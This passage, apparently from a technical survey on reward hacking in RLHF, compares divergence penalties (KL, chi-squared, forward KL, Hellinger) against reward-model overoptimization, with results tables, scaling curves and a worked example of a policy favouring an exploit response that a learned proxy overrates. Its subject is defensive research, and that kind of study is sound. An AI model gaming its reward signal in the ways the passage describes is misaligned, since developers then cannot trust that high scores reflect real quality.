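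In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, because similar actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

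Their experiments compared four kinds of penalty, each at its best weight. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
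| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Any of the penalties is far better than none. Applying the penalty to visits instead of actions usually matters more than changing the divergence, although chi-squared has a clear advantage in the grid world. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing visits is the same as penalizing actions, and chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27.

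### Overoptimization curves

The standard measurements of reward hacking come from Gao and colleagues. They replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the true reward, and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. They then plotted true reward against d, the square root of the policy's reverse KL from its starting point. True reward rose and then fell as d increased. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was d(a − bd), with constants a and b fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, it was d(a − b log d). The first formula, fitted to values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

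Gao and colleagues found that an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so one KL budget does not suit both methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

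Aouad and colleagues asked how large the KL budget K should be for a given number of comparisons M. For Gaussian rewards, they prove that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The budget should therefore grow with log M, or by only about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Besides best-of-n, they reweighted 8,192 reference responses per prompt by e^(r/β), which approximates the reverse KL optimum without training a policy. For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and √M explained 80.3 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula.

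Reward hacking also depends on how the policy is optimized and how the reward model is trained. Resetting the reference several times has the same reverse KL optimum as using a smaller β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed that the two approaches reach similar proxy rewards, but found that resets give significantly higher true reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the KL penalty greatly improved the policy when the reward model was an ordinary one, but was unnecessary when the reward model was trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses.

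### Correcting the reward model during training

Most of these results concern a fixed reward model. Wu and colleagues study online training, in which annotators keep comparing new responses. In each round, their first algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a preference, and refits the reward model. It then adds a bonus to responses whose rewards are uncertain. Their second algorithm needs no bonus. It uses the derivative of f to calculate which responses' probabilities would change most if the reward estimate were wrong, and samples those responses more often.

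The first algorithm's total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, and the second algorithm's final shortfall shrinks like 1/T. Both results hold for a wide range of f-divergences. Adding a bonus for uncertainty works here because new comparisons arrive during learning. An overrated response soon appears in a comparison, and the annotators' preference corrects its score. χPO is cautious instead because it learns from a fixed dataset, where the mistake would remain.

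These bounds have little bearing on persistent errors in the reward. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that one of a finite set of candidate reward functions is exactly right. If every candidate misses the same problem, or an exploit also fools the annotators, more comparisons do not remove the error, and the total shortfall can grow in proportion to T. The bounded range also excludes the heavy-tailed rewards for which the divergences behave differently.

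The shortfall is the gap in penalised true reward between the policy and the optimum for the same penalty. A small shortfall under forward KL therefore means only that the policy is close to the forward KL optimum, not that forward KL protects against hacking better than another penalty would.

### Diversity penalties and rare high scores

The earlier results for λ imply that a forward KL optimum over whole responses has an average score within β of the highest score any response can get, no matter how rare that response is. Bounding the rewards makes the optimum finite, but it gives little protection if the range of rewards is much larger than β. For Starling and β = 0.1, the average would be at least 2.14, close to the score of the adversarial string. In practice, a run would probably never sample that string, so limited sampling protects the model more than the penalty does.

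These problems do not arise when an accurate checker gives every correct answer 1 and every other answer 0, because the highest score is then common and always marks a correct answer. If a few wrong answers also pass the check, the choice among smooth penalties on whole responses does not change the share of passing answers that are wrong, since all of these penalties keep answers with equal rewards in their original proportions. For example, if the reference policy answers a problem correctly 19 per cent of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes 1 per cent of the time, raising the pass rate to 60 per cent gives 57 per cent correct answers and 3 per cent wrong answers that pass.

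Learned rewards are different because an error can give one response a far higher reward than all the others. In the running example, the proxy scores C at 3, and the table gives the average true reward for different true values of C. In the first two columns, each penalty has the weight that brings the proxy reward to 0.630. In the last two, β = 1.

| Penalty | Equal proxy reward, C worth −1 | Equal proxy reward, C worth 10 | β = 1, C worth −1 | β = 1, C worth 3 |
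|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Chi-squared | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Reverse KL | 0.03 | 1.67 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Hellinger | −0.04 | 1.80 | −0.52 | 1.84 |
| Forward KL | −0.07 | 1.85 | −0.61 | 2.02 |

If C is an exploit, only chi-squared improves on the reference, whichever way we compare the penalties. If C is really worth 3, forward KL is the best penalty at β = 1. If the developer is unsure whether C is worth 3 or −1, forward KL has a higher expected true reward than chi-squared at β = 1 when the chance that C is worth 3 exceeds 30 per cent.

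Much of this advantage comes from the weaker restraint, and a developer who trusts the scores could get it by lowering β. With chi-squared, β = 0.044 also brings the average reward to 2.02. The chi-squared policy never gives the useless response A and gives B and C about equally often, whereas forward KL at β = 1 gives C 66 per cent of the time and A 30 per cent. A user who sees one answer might prefer the chi-squared policy, while a user who can draw several and keep the best would prefer the forward KL policy.

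At equal proxy reward, forward KL beats chi-squared only if C is worth more than its score. This can happen, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward to a fixed range would guard against extreme errors, but would leave the agent no reason to distinguish a large gain from an enormous one. If C earns 10 and clipping reduces its score to 3, the penalties with small α recover some of the lost incentive, but they would do the same for an accounting error whose score was also clipped to 3.
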